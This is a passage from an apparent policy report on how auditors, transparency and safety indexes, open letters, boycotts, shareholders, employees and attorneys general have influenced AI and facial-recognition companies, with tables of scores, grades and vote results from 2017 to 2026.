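| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17% | 4.4% |
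| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Microsoft and Megvii cut their errors on darker-skinned women by about 90%, and IBM cut its errors by about half. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported Buolamwini's point that such improvements show physics is not the core of the problem. The companies could have built better products earlier.

Amazon and Kairos, which the news site FedScoop described as "a kind of control group", are a loose one. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may also have been improving, only more slowly. Buolamwini and Gebru also had not chosen their three companies at random. IBM said when the audit came out that it had already spent nine months on a more accurate service, which would mean it started before seeing the results. The biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, but that group also had the most errors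 to remove.

Amazon's later product update strengthens the case. Amazon had disputed the 2019 study, but *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on auditing facial recognition, reports that both Amazon and Microsoft released updated products after auditors published results about them. By then, both companies had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task auditors had publicly tested. The paper concludes that a public audit may push companies to fix only the task it covers.

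Twitter similarly stopped using its photo-cropping software for most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). In all these cases, the critics could show exactly what was wrong, and engineers could fix it without giving up the product.

Critics who objected to facial recognition altogether waited longer for companies to act. In June 2020 IBM abandoned its general-purpose facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. The audits had helped make the case against facial recognition, but the companies made these decisions during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

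### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, applies the same idea to companies that build large AI models. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the improvement to information that companies had never published before, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This is unusually direct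 evidence of influence, because the information appeared in reports that companies had written for the index. Some of it was easy to provide, though. Several companies, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

In 2025 the average fell to 41, but the researchers had changed the test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made several of the others stricter. The mix of companies had also changed, but six appear in all three editions.

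| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

These six kept part of their gains even on the harder test. Stricter indicators probably explain some of the fall after 2024, but they can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost two. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

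Many companies also stopped cooperating. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but only seven of 23 did so in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that prepared their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to do it the next year. Of the companies that declined altogether, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

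Refusing to take part in the index probably lowers a company's score. In 2025, companies that responded to their provisional scores with corrections and new information helped to raise the average by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much work a company puts into it. But there is no other obvious penalty for dropping out.

Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency table. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, a transparency score can lead the worst performers to improve but will have much less effect on the rest.

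### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute grades a wider range of conduct, including how companies test models, protect whistleblowers and plan for extreme risks. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies for the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
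| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D | D- |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The index has persuaded some companies to answer questions. Five companies completed its survey for the December 2025 edition. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency. Five companies also completed the survey in 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. Meta's grade went up and xAI's went down. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, which is a real change, although the reviewers also had more evidence about Meta than before. When Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 edition, it received the reply "Legacy media lies", which looked automatic.

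Companies moved the other way on their most expensive safety promise, which was to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned this pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place after dropping its promise. The reviewers are supposed to grade against a fixed standard, but a company that wants to call itself the safest only has to stay ahead of the others, which is easier when they are retreating too. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but Anthropic had not done so by December 2026.

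The grades are an imperfect measure of safety. The reviewers rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute's own projects: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably disagree with the statement and still run its laboratories carefully.

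### Open letters and hunger strikes

Campaigners can use a letter or a protest to demand something no index measures, such as an end to a whole line of research. The table compares the demands made in the best-known letters and protests with what the companies did.

| Action | Demand | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All laboratories pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company announced a pause |
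| Hunger strike at Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic stops racing to build more powerful AI | No public concession |
| Hunger strike at Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its chief executive commits to stopping if the other companies stop too | He later said he would support a pause on similar terms |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | No leading company adopted the demand |
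| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | The public rejects Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Anthropic defended its strategy |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so for a while OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

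Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did sign a different statement that May. This single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it was a very small concession, because it committed their companies to nothing in particular. But it probably made the subject more respectable, and campaigners have reminded the companies of the signatures ever since.

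Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet after a little over two weeks. Google DeepMind answered journalists with a general statement that safety was a priority.

Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. That is very close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted, though it was an interview answer rather than a commitment. Hassabis had been calling for caution for years, so he might have said the same thing without them. The strike's main effect may have been to give the interviewer a reason to ask.

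By mid-2026 this position had become common. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported in June that Anthropic had called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". OpenAI said something similar within days of Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time, on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

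Three years of letters and protests may have helped make a pause something executives could endorse in public. But by then the companies had other reasons to endorse one. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and the American government had restricted the release of its successor. An offer to stop if everyone else stops also asks less of a company than the original demand, since the company would not lose business to its rivals and need not change anything until they stop.

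### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The most pointed letter so far, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the letter, which a coalition published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories agree on very little else about AI, and that some of them want companies to build it as fast as possible.

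The organisers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting such work to investors as an advantage, of weakening its promise to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The charge about the promise is well documented. The first charge is harder to assess, because Anthropic would reply that it is better for a careful company to do this work than for a careless one to do it alone.

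Anthropic was probably targeted because it has more of a reputation for safety to lose than a company like xAI, even though campaigners had graded several other companies far lower. The statement's preamble complains that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and profits from the image. The Rainforest Action Network made a similar choice when it campaigned against Ford instead of General Motors.

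An Anthropic spokesperson, responding to the company's safety critics, told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that it had set out to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to that vision. When trading opened, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters the same day to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI, but Anthropic did not agree to one.

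The statement did not deter investors either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its market value then fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to nearer $1 trillion by late November. AI shares were falling generally that month, so it would be a mistake to attribute the drop to the statement.

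The signatories asked everyone else to reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power. They did not ask Anthropic to do anything specific, so the company had no demand it could meet. They may have been trying to reach researchers deciding where to work and legislators deciding whom to believe, in which case the effect will take longer to appear and will be hard to measure.

A narrower complaint had got a quick result five months earlier. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it applied some safeguards without telling users. AI researchers objected, and within about two days the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", Fortune (2026) reported. The researchers used the product and knew exactly what they wanted, and disclosing a safeguard is much easier for a company than delaying a model.

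### Should AI campaigners copy the cage-free campaigns?

Some campaigners think AI safety groups should learn from animal-welfare groups, which have won thousands of concessions from food companies despite having small budgets. An animal-welfare group usually starts by asking a restaurant chain or supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, the group publishes footage from farms, protests at the company's premises and contacts its executives until the company agrees. The group then moves on to a similar company, which has just seen the consequences of refusing.

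Companies have kept many of the pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that runs such campaigns, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89 per cent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023. McDonald's finished its switch to cage-free eggs in the United States early in 2024, almost two years ahead of schedule.

That figure counts pledges, however, so a small chain counts as much as a giant one. Progress across the American egg supply has been less impressive. Meeting every pledge for 2025 and 2026 would have required roughly 70 per cent of the country's hens to be cage-free. The share was about 40 per cent in 2024, up from well under 20 per cent in 2016. Walmart, the largest grocer, acknowledged that it would probably miss its 2025 target. Laws in California and other states also forced part of the increase, so the pledges don't account for all of it. Even so, tens of millions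 of hens left cages, a far bigger change than any campaign has achieved with AI companies.

Campaigns aimed at AI companies differ from the egg campaigns in several ways. Hundreds of companies buy eggs in bulk, so campaigners could start with the easiest targets and use each success to put pressure on the next company. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so persuading three of them would cover much of the industry, but campaigners have few easy targets to practise on.

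Demands on AI companies are also less clear than demands for cage-free eggs. An inspector can check whether a hen is in a cage, but there is no equivalent test for "develop AI safely". Even METR could not get OpenAI to publish its criteria for classifying a model as dangerous.

Cost is probably the largest difference between cage-free campaigns and campaigns aimed at AI companies. To take invented figures, suppose a restaurant chain uses 50 million eggs a year and cage-free eggs cost three cents more each. A pledge to use only cage-free eggs would cost the chain $1.5 million a year, some of which it could pass on to diners. Suppose also that an AI company expects a new model to earn $500 million a month, and campaigners want a three-month delay. If that income is lost rather than postponed, the delay would cost $1.5 billion, a thousand times as much. A protest that would worry the restaurant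 chain might not even persuade the AI company to meet the campaigners.

Campaigners also have less influence over AI companies' customers than animal welfare campaigners have over supermarket shoppers. Shoppers can easily switch supermarkets, but AI companies earn much of their money from businesses that have built their own software around a model, which makes a boycott harder to organise. The harm is also harder to show to the public, because most people who see a film of caged hens understand the problem at once, while an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be filmed.

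These objections count heavily against copying the campaigns to win a pause, but much less against copying them for demands that resemble cage-free eggs, such as publishing a safety framework by a fixed date. The Midas Project, a small watchdog founded in 2024, has tried this. In May 2025 it publicised that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final framework, and xAI published one in August. The watchdog wasn't the only influence, because in July xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which requires a framework. It would probably have had to write one fairly soon anyway.

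Animal-welfare groups also check whether companies keep their promises. They publish lists of companies that have missed their deadlines and follow up with them, sometimes for a decade. Campaigners who win a promise from an AI company should also budget for monitoring it in the years after the announcement.

### How companies push back

Most companies ignore critics or issue a short statement, but some have gone further. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways.

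OpenAI's most controversial response was to subpoena its critics in 2025, while it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its restructuring. NBC News reported that it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

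Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the demand to his home. The demand covered private messages about California's SB 53, which Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had discussed the restructuring with, including journalists and congressional offices.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

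Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions. A company facing a rival in court may reasonably ask whether that rival is paying its critics, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode's messages about a state safety bill seem much less relevant to Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

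Even a subpoena that turns up nothing can hurt a small group, which has to pay lawyers and take staff away from other work. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the subpoenas are part of the effort a company makes to lower a campaign's chance of success. They also gave the critics publicity they could not have bought, and did not silence them. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven experts who graded OpenAI for the July 2026 safety index. One reviewer can't move an average very far, but OpenAI could fairly object to being graded by the head of a group it had subpoenaed.

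Companies and their backers can also spend on elections, where campaigners find it hardest to compete. In August 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into political groups that favour the industry. That is more than 40 times the Rainforest Action Network's annual budget when it campaigned against the banks.

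## Can investors, donors, customers and employees force a change?

Donors, investors, customers and employees can threaten to withhold something an AI company needs, which most protesters cannot do. Such threats have sometimes worked within days, but they have worked against safety as well as for it, because these groups may want the company to move faster or drop a restriction.

### A board seat for $30 million

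In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership, in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares for the grant. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work the money paid for (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017).

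Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Because of those ties, Karnofsky stepped down in 2021, after the Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. His successor was Helen Toner, whom he had managed at Open Philanthropy, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. The three years of funding had ended by then. OpenAI (2021) introduced Toner mainly as a policy researcher at Georgetown University, and nothing in its announcement suggests that Open Philanthropy had a right to choose the new director.

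In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members, the minimum for a majority, voted to remove Sam Altman. They were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Altman returned within five days, Toner and McCauley left the board, and the succession of directors linked to Open Philanthropy ended.

The best argument that the grant bought influence is that Toner's vote was needed to dismiss the chief executive. A donor with no shares had used $30 million to place her predecessor on a very small board. Few outside organisations have come so close to changing who runs a leading AI company. Directors can also influence decisions in private conversations, so the seat may have given the donor more influence than outsiders can see.

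The argument that it failed starts with how little the directors knew. Toner later said the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). A director who hears about the company's most important product that way can't supervise it well. When the board used its authority to fire Altman, employees and investors reversed the decision. By then Microsoft had agreed to invest about $10 billion, more than 300 times the grant, while Open Philanthropy had no payments left to withhold.

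OpenAI may also have gained more than money from the grant. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement could have helped OpenAI recruit researchers who worried about safety, though nobody has measured that effect.

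The firing is also weak evidence that a donor's safety agenda had reached the board. Toner (2023) wrote when she resigned that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company effectively, not because they wanted to slow its work. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

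On balance, the grant gave Open Philanthropy a real share in supervising OpenAI, but not enough power to make a contested decision last. It might have got more durable terms in 2017, when $10 million a year still mattered to OpenAI, by asking for a permanent right to fill the board seat or for guaranteed access to information.

### How shareholders voted on AI

Shareholders in a listed company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting. In most resolutions on AI, they ask for a report, and the board usually doesn't have to comply even if a majority votes in favour. No AI resolution has passed at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta or Microsoft in 2025 or 2026.

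The table draws on *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and on official results from Microsoft. The estimates for independent shareholders come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, and *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger Mr. CorpGov.

| Meeting | Proposal | All votes | Estimate for independent holders |
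|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.3% | None available |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Same | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 9.9% | None available |
| Meta, 2026 | Same | 10.2% | 32.9% |
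| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on AI's effect on climate targets | 20.1% | None available |
| Amazon, 2026 | Same | 18.4% | None available |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | Not needed, as no founder controls the vote |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Review of checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% | Not needed |

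Alphabet's founders and other insiders hold almost all of a special class of shares with ten votes each. On the 2026 data proposal, shareholders cast 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes in favour. If holders of the special shares cast all 8.36 billion of their votes against it, about 38 per cent of the remaining 4.01 billion votes were in favour. This estimate of independent support is too high if some insiders did not vote.

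The founders of Alphabet and Meta can defeat any shareholder proposal. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 53 per cent of the voting power at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent at Meta. In 2026, proposals to give every share one vote won only 31 per cent of the vote at Alphabet and 27 per cent at Meta, although an estimated 96 and 85 per cent of the independent votes were in favour.

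However, most independent shareholders also voted against the AI proposals, so founders' shares do not explain why they lost. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A proposal for a worker-oriented council on AI at Amazon received 0.001 per cent support. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholder proposals of all kinds across the market rose to 27.9 per cent in 2026, although founders' votes make the comparison somewhat unfair to the AI proposals.

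A shareholder proposal can influence a company before anyone votes. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only proposal that year that arguably influenced the company, though Alphabet may have wanted the committee anyway.

Investors can also resubmit losing proposals with more support. They have resubmitted the Microsoft proposal on misuse for a vote on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

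### Fewer chances to vote, and Anthropic's listing

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American companies to put eligible shareholder proposals on the ballot. SEC staff used to review companies' requests to leave proposals out. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed in five cases, sponsors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. The SEC stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude that season reached the ballot.

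The SEC has since proposed abolishing the rule. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) sets out arguments shareholders can use to ask Congress to oppose the change. Microsoft has promised to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It made the promise in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft gave up little, since it can still ask shareholders to vote against their proposals.

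Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave outsiders a new place to raise questions, but little voting power. Under the current rule, even someone with $25,000 of shares must hold them for a year before filing a proposal, so an investor who bought at the listing would have to wait until November 2027. The founders, who hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, could then defeat the proposal. The listing probably helps outsiders more through disclosure, because Anthropic now has to tell investors about important risks.

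Investors have more influence when a company still needs their money. OpenAI's backers helped restore Altman in 2023 and later questioned the planned erotic chat mode. OpenAI had reason to listen because it expected to raise more capital. Selling shares in a public company puts less pressure on it, because the shares pass to someone else.

### What boycotts achieve

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined why some companies give in to boycotts. It covered 133 boycotts that five national American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. The boycotts targeted 177 companies, and about a quarter led to a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since many never reach a national newspaper.

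Boycotts seldom worked by reducing sales. Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* quotes Brayden King as saying that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and reports that media attention matters more than the number of petition signatures. A target's share price fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. Companies were more likely to concede if their reputation or sales had already suffered, according to the civilresistance.info page *Brayden King*.

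King and the sociologist Sarah Soule found a similar pattern in 28 years of protests against companies. BYU News reported that the number of protesters made no difference to the share price, and that boycotts did no more damage than other protests. A small AI safety group might find this somewhat encouraging, but a fall of less than 1 per cent would be hard to notice in shares as volatile as Anthropic's.

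In early 2026 OpenAI faced an unusually visible boycott called QuitGPT, which asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because of a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the government had turned against Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in one day, and Anthropic's Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps.

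The organisers soon claimed 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared a message. Even if every participant had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.2 per cent of its about 900 million weekly users. But within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added contract terms against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

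OpenAI kept the contract. Its own employees had also objected, so the new terms can't be credited to the boycott alone. Unlike in most AI boycotts, customers could move to a company that had just refused the terms they disliked.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a customer can push an AI company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks failed, and in February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

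An ordinary customer can only withdraw its own business, but the Pentagon's designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose other customers' business too. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of its two designations as a supply chain risk, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal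 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic had still not accepted the Pentagon's terms after seven months of this pressure. The contract was small for Anthropic, which would raise about 400 times as much from its listing. Anthropic could also have lost staff and customers who valued its limits if it had given in, as OpenAI's experience with QuitGPT suggests. The dispute may have had more effect on other AI companies, which now know what they can lose by refusing.

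A government could also use its purchases to demand more safety, for example by buying only models that independent evaluators have tested. In this case the government used them to demand fewer restrictions. Outside groups that hope to influence an AI company through a large customer therefore need to know what that customer wants.

### Employees and the groups that help them

In 2018, Google's employees won the best-known concession. The company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. At the start of June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

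The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a small sum for Google, whereas experienced AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. In terms of the earlier inequality, Google stood to lose much more by refusing than by complying. The employees did not stop the military programme, because other contractors took over the work.

Google removed its pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help protect national security. Employees had less leverage by then. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel, which showed that it worried less than before about losing staff who protested.

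Employees can also use their power against the people who are supposed to supervise a company. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they helped defeat the directors' attempt to hold Altman to account. Many owned shares, and a planned share sale valuing the company at $86 billion was at risk. Some may have thought the board was wrong, but they also had a financial reason to want Altman back.

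Outside groups can give employees support and evidence. During the Maven protest, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, organised a letter of support from researchers. New facts can add a lot to a protest, as they did at Microsoft. Employees and former employees were already protesting about the company's work for Israel when The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud service for surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft investigated, found evidence that supported the report, and in September cut off a military intelligence unit's access to some services, according to GeekWire. It acted more than two months before shareholders voted on its human rights checks.

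Employees may also need help to speak out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms and began releasing former staff from them. The next month, a group of current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public about risks. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who later signed the statement against Anthropic, represented some of them for free, which matters a lot to people who might otherwise risk most of their savings by talking to a journalist.

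### Speed, cost and durability

| Group and case | Time to a result | What the group could withhold | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor: OpenAI's board seat | Seat in 2017, decisive vote in 2023 | $10 million a year, for three years | The seat's influence ended in November 2023 |
| Public shareholders: AI proposals | One vote a year | Votes that founders or other investors can outnumber | No proposal passed |
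| Subscribers: QuitGPT | Days | Subscriptions from a small share of users | OpenAI changed the contract but kept it |
| Government: Anthropic | No concession after seven months | A $200 million contract and some contractors' business | One designation still stood after the September ruling |
| Employees: Project Maven | About two months | Scarce researchers | The weapons pledge lasted over six years |
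| Employees: Altman's return | Five days | Nearly the whole workforce | Altman was still chief executive in December 2026 |

These cases are well known, so they probably make the groups look more powerful than they usually are. Even so, employees have more leverage than donors or subscribers, because a successful AI company can usually find money elsewhere but cannot quickly replace most of its researchers.

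Concessions tend to weaken once the group that won them can no longer repeat its threat. Open Philanthropy's payments ended three years before its former employee's vote, and Google dropped its pledge after becoming more willing to fire protesters. Employees' leverage may shrink further if AI takes over more of their work, because a company whose models do much of the research loses less when an employee resigns.

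## What can outside groups obtain through courts and attorneys general?

Unlike employees, courts and attorneys general have leverage over a company even when it doesn't need them, because they can demand documents, set deadlines and impose penalties. Outside groups rarely have these powers, so they have to sue or persuade an official to act. Their biggest success this way came in 2025, when OpenAI gave up its plan to free its business from its non-profit's control.

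### Why two attorneys general could block OpenAI's plan

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, so they cannot simply give them to investors. The public cannot easily go to court to enforce this duty, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California also had authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI cites a state law that covers charities registered elsewhere.

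In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. The non-profit would have received shares and funded work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that it needed this change to attract investors. It also had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment round, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*.

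In January 2024 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's non-profit status. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the company from escaping the non-profit's control. Later that month the Not For Private Gain coalition, which included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, made a similar request to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

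On 5 May OpenAI conceded the petitioners' main demand, announcing that the non-profit would keep control after all. Ten days later it still rejected their criticism, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions".

### What the critics asked for and what they got

The critics' demands differed. The table compares the main ones with OpenAI's first plan and the terms the two attorneys general accepted in October 2025.

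| Demand | First plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit keeps control | It loses control | Granted, though the non-profit's board may later give up the special shares that carry this control |
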